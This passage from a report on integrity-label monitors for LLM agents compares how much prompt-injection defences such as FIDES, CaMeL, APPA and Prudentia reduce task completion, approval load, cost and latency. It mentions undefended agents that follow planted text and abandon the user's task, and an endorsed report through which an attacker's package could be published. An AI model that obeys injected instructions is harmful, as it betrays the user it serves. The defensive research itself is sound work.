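SPA also checks a tool call's arguments, which Costa and colleagues' policies did not, and Girrens and Wang found a larger loss in completed tasks. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, the checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, a relative drop of about 45%, compared with about 22% for FIDES with o1.

The checks cut the share of SPA's runs that reached execution from about 81% to 37%. The checker rejected about 53%. A smarter planner might avoid some of these rejections, but not when the user's task is to act on outside data. SPA is a better guide than FIDES to what the software company should expect, because the content of a patch matters as much as the decision to publish it.

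Protecting the planner from tool descriptions reduced task completion even more. In SPA's optional mode, where the model plans with imaginary tools, 14.1% of tasks succeeded before any integrity checks. In about three-quarters of runs, the program couldn't match the imaginary tools to real ones. This loss comes from the interface, and better matching could probably recover much of it.

Zhou and colleagues tested four recent models (Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4) on AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks. They compared their own agent, which uses a low-water mark, with CaMeL.

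| Agent | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' agent | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |
| CaMeL | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |

Across the four models, the policies reduced completion from 76% to 44% for Zhou and colleagues' agent and from 73% to 24% for CaMeL. With only 21 tasks, the difference between the two agents is uncertain for any single model, but it also appeared in the much larger set of runs with planted text. CaMeL probably lost more because it writes its whole program before reading anything, while the other agent can read a message and then choose its next step. CaMeL's 24% is also far below its reported 77%, partly because chat is one of the settings with the most data-dependent tasks, so an average over all of AgentDojo can be a poor guide to a particular job.

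These results show that the rules still limit what newer models can complete without human approval. A stronger model uses handles better, but the monitor restricts how it acts on untrusted data just as much.

### Refusals that offer a way forward

The loss also depends on what happens after a refusal. Kravchenko and colleagues tested how much APPA's lists of remedies and disposable branches help. They wrote 20 multi-step office scenarios, called Bench-Corp, in which an agent has to keep working after reading something restricted. With APPA, three models completed 88–90% of runs. Similar agents with enforcement off completed 90–92.5%, so APPA lowered the completion rate only slightly.

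Kravchenko and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 Luna with parts of the system removed. Completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without disposable branches, which isolate the agent's risky reading, and to 35.0% without the lists of remedies, which tell the agent what it can do next. The lists had the larger effect, although they also tell the agent when to use a branch.

These results probably make APPA look better than it is. Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to test recovery, and the lead author works at Archestra, which sells a product based on APPA. Two versions of FIDES completed only 36–46% of the same runs, but Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their FIDES policies didn't express several of the rules the scenarios required, such as doing one step before another. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about FIDES in general.

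On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark written by other researchers, APPA completed 64–77% of runs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash under ordinary prompts, it completed 64.2%, compared with 72.5% for one version of FIDES. The whole difference came from tasks that use stored memory, where APPA completed 71 of 150 runs and FIDES completed all 150. That version of FIDES completed them because it had no check between the memory and the user, which left that route unprotected.

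### Counting approvals

Comparing completion rates alone can make enforcement look worse than it is. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier tests stopped a defended agent at the first forbidden action but let an undefended agent do anything. Many products ask a person to approve each consequential action, so the undefended agent should count as needing all of those approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues therefore count v, the number of actions in a run that need a person's approval. They report two measures:

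- the approval load, which is the sum of v over all completed tasks;
- the completion rate at k, which is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

The rate at k = 0 is the share of tasks an agent can finish without human approval. With no limit on k, it is the ordinary completion rate. The table gives the paper's results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Prudentia, the paper's FIDES-based agent, has to justify reading hidden content.

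| Agent | Completed alone | Completed with any number of approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Plain with labels, approval only if a check fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two rows describe the same runs. Adding labels did not change what the agent did, but it showed that about a fifth of the approvals were unnecessary. Prudentia needed roughly one approval for every 11 completed tasks, while the plain agent needed about three for every four completed tasks. Prudentia also completed as many tasks without human approval as the plain agent did with it.

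Prudentia needs fewer approvals mainly because it takes the policy into account when it plans. Its tool descriptions include the rules, and it can see its own context label. It can also ask the user to endorse content before reading it, so that the user doesn't have to approve each later action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten jobs. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten after one question instead of asking for ten separate approvals.

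One endorsement may take more than a tenth of the work of ten approvals, though. The user has to read the whole email carefully, because anything planted in it becomes trusted at once. If the manager endorsed W's report this way, O could add the attacker's package without asking again. Ten approvals would give the manager ten chances to notice something wrong, although the manager might stop paying attention before the tenth.

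The gain also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished fewer tasks on its own than FIDES (42.5% versus 50.3%) and needed about three times as many approvals. Prudentia's rules and extra tools seem to help only a model that can plan with them.

Kolluri and colleagues' figures are optimistic in three ways. First, the researchers count approvals only in completed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept repeating actions that failed the checks, and a real user would have had to respond to at least some of the resulting approval requests. Second, they assume that people always approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. Third, they use Costa and colleagues' policies, which don't require trusted arguments. A company that also checked the arguments would need more approvals, perhaps many more.

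On WASP, where the agent posts a comment or votes on a web page containing planted text, Prudentia needed no human approvals, while the plain agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task, depending on the model and website. Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks in every case. With o4-mini on the Reddit pages, it completed 63.9% of tasks, compared with 36.1% for the plain agent. The plain agent often followed the planted text and abandoned the user's task. So enforcement can increase completed work when attacks are common, an effect that tests without attacks can't measure. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, both data independent, so it is about the easiest case for this kind of agent.

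Labels can replace approvals only where the approvals exist to stop attacks. Kolluri and colleagues note that a person may also be needed to catch the model's own mistakes or satisfy a regulation. The developer who reads O's patch does some of both, so the software company couldn't drop that review even if every label were correct.

### Time, tokens and money

Of the rules' drawbacks, extra computation is the easiest to measure and probably the least important. Kolluri and colleagues estimated the price of an average AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

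| Tasks | Plain agent with labels | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.0 cents | 1.7 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Travel | 1.1 cents | 3.3 cents | 6.3 cents |
| Banking | 0.4 cents | 1.5 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Chat | 0.5 cents | 2.2 cents | 4.7 cents |

Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much as the plain agent, mostly because of longer instructions and extra planning steps. But the difference was never more than about 5 cents, while a minute spent on an approval costs a dollar if the developer earns $60 an hour. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't tried to reduce the computing cost.

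Delays may matter more to a user who is waiting. With o4-mini, the average travel task took 6.5 turns for the plain agent, 8.0 for FIDES and 12.3 for Prudentia. Zhou and colleagues' agent took about three times as long as CaMeL in total, because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to data. Rewriting programs that the type checker rejected took up only 3.4% of the running time.

Restrictions can even save computation. Zhou and colleagues also had agents search the web and write lists of citations on 100 computer science topics. Their restricted agent could write only entries from a trusted database, while an ordinary agent wrote entries from search results and its own memory. The ordinary agent used about 65 times as many input tokens, probably because the restricted agent's programs could sort and copy entries without passing all of them through the model. The ordinary agent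 also got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while the restricted agent made no such errors in 925.

### When splitting the work helps

Each subagent has its own context, so dividing a task among subagents can limit label creep, depending on which agent reads the results. In the earlier example, each of ten reports has a 20% chance of being untrusted. If each report calls for a separate action, a single agent that reads and acts on them in turn can take 3.6 of the ten actions on average. Ten subagents that each read and act on one report can take eight on average.

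If the subagents only summarise the reports and O reads all ten summaries, splitting the work doesn't help. O stays at level 2 with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, the same as if it had read the originals. The arrangement that saves the most actions also gives ten subagents the power to act, which many developers use an orchestrator to avoid. Passing the reports by handle is the main way to keep O at its level while letting only O take consequential actions.

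Gregory and colleagues studied the effect of structure in November 2026, using a simulation without language models. Each simulated task was a random network of up to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others. The simulation assigned the calls to agents and marked some calls as sources of restricted data. An agent that received restricted data stayed restricted, as under the low-water mark policy. The loss was the share of tool calls that introduced restricted data or ran in a restricted context.

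For each task, the simulation also calculated the loss in an ideal system, where agents have direct links only to the agents whose results they need. With five agents doing the work and four of 20 calls restricted, the arrangements compared as follows:

| Arrangement | Loss beyond the ideal |
|---|---|
| Every agent linked to every other | about 0 points |
| Ring | about 3 points |
| Hierarchy with managers and a supervisor | about 4 points |
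| Star with an orchestrator at the centre | about 5 points |

The usual design, with an orchestrator at the centre, was the worst of the four. Everything passes through the central agent, so it picks up restricted data early and then spreads the restriction to agents that would otherwise have avoided it. Across nine arrangements, those with a higher density of direct links tended strongly to have a lower loss (rank correlation of −0.96).

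The 5 points could be too low for an orchestrator like O, which also has to publish. Gregory and colleagues gave the central agent no tool calls of its own, so a drop in its integrity level mattered only through its effect on other agents. The 5 points could also be too high, because the simulated central agent observed everything it forwarded. If O forwarded W's report to F by handle, O's level wouldn't drop and O wouldn't lower the agents it spoke to next. Handles could therefore remove much of the disadvantage of a star without adding any links.

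The measure of loss also only roughly indicates how many tasks fail. It counts a restricted web search, which the monitor would allow, the same as a restricted release, which it would refuse. Consequential actions usually come late in a task, when labels have had the most time to fall, so most tasks could still fail at the last step even if only a modest share of calls is restricted.

Increasing the number of working agents from five to 20 reduced the loss, since each agent read less. But in the star, the ring and the hierarchy, the actual loss usually fell by less than the ideal loss. Fully linked systems benefited more from the extra agents, but they have 190 links to monitor with 20 agents, up from 10 with five, while a star needs only one link per subagent.

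Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, and say that one type would need 70% fewer links on average than a fully linked system. The five-agent network they tested had seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer. It did better than a ring, which has five links, but a test that small is little evidence of how a much sparser network would do.

Grouping the tools that introduce restricted data was more clearly useful, because it lowered the loss in every arrangement compared with assigning the same tools at random. The software company already does this by giving W all the public reading and keeping T on the company repository. If W and T could each do both jobs, any report from either might be at level 0.

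But even with the ideal arrangement of agents, at least 20% of calls count as lost when four of 20 are restricted. Gregory and colleagues conclude that arranging the agents well can reduce the need for a way to raise labels but can't eliminate it.

Splitting a job into requests made over time didn't reduce the loss in completed tasks from the checks either. Counting each task equally, SPA without checks completed more tasks in Girrens and Wang's multi-request version of AgentDojo than in the original (60.8% against 52.6%), perhaps because each request was simpler. But adding the checks lowered completion by 27.8 percentage points in the multi-request version and 24.8 in the original.

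Splitting can also make the loss worse, because O can see the bug numbers if it lists the bugs itself, but not if W reports them. A long-lived subagent causes a similar problem, because T would still have the low label from yesterday's job when it starts today's. Starting a new subagent for each job avoids this, but the new subagent has to repeat some of the earlier work.

### Are the losses a fault?

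Arguably, many of these losses show the rule working as intended. A banking agent that follows any payment instructions in a file is vulnerable to anyone who can change the file, and the monitor can't distinguish a landlord's real bill from an attacker's copy. A benchmark credits an undefended agent for completing this task, but the agent completes it through the same behaviour an attacker would exploit. On this view, the undefended score was too high. Zhou and colleagues add that a check with many false alarms is still useful as a filter, because any action it passes needs no further review for the attacks it covers.

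Users still need to complete legitimate tasks, such as paying a bill. If the monitor refuses half of these tasks, people will look for ways around it, such as switching it off. Costa and colleagues, Kolluri and colleagues, and Kravchenko and colleagues all warn that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. None of the three studied real users, so their results don't show how soon this happens or how often people would disable the checks. LOMAC offers some historical evidence that people work around rules that block legitimate tasks, since Fraser had to exempt several programs from the low-water mark to keep ordinary systems working.

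Each view is right about some of the losses. When an agent confuses two handles or reads a list it didn't need, the refusal protects nobody. The results with o1 and GPT-5 suggest that better models and policy-aware planning can remove much of that waste. When a consequential action depends on untrusted text, the refusal is correct, which leaves open who should decide instead. It is misleading to count these refusals as lost utility, but even if they are intended, the task remains unfinished.

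The rules add fairly little work to the manager's request. The release needs one approval, from a developer who would probably review a patch before release anyway. But if the company wanted O to publish 200 small fixes a day, a developer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 16 hours. The company would then be tempted to approve patches unread or let O publish without review. It would do better to use the narrow answers that let O write some patches from trusted code alone, and accept that the other fixes will have to wait.
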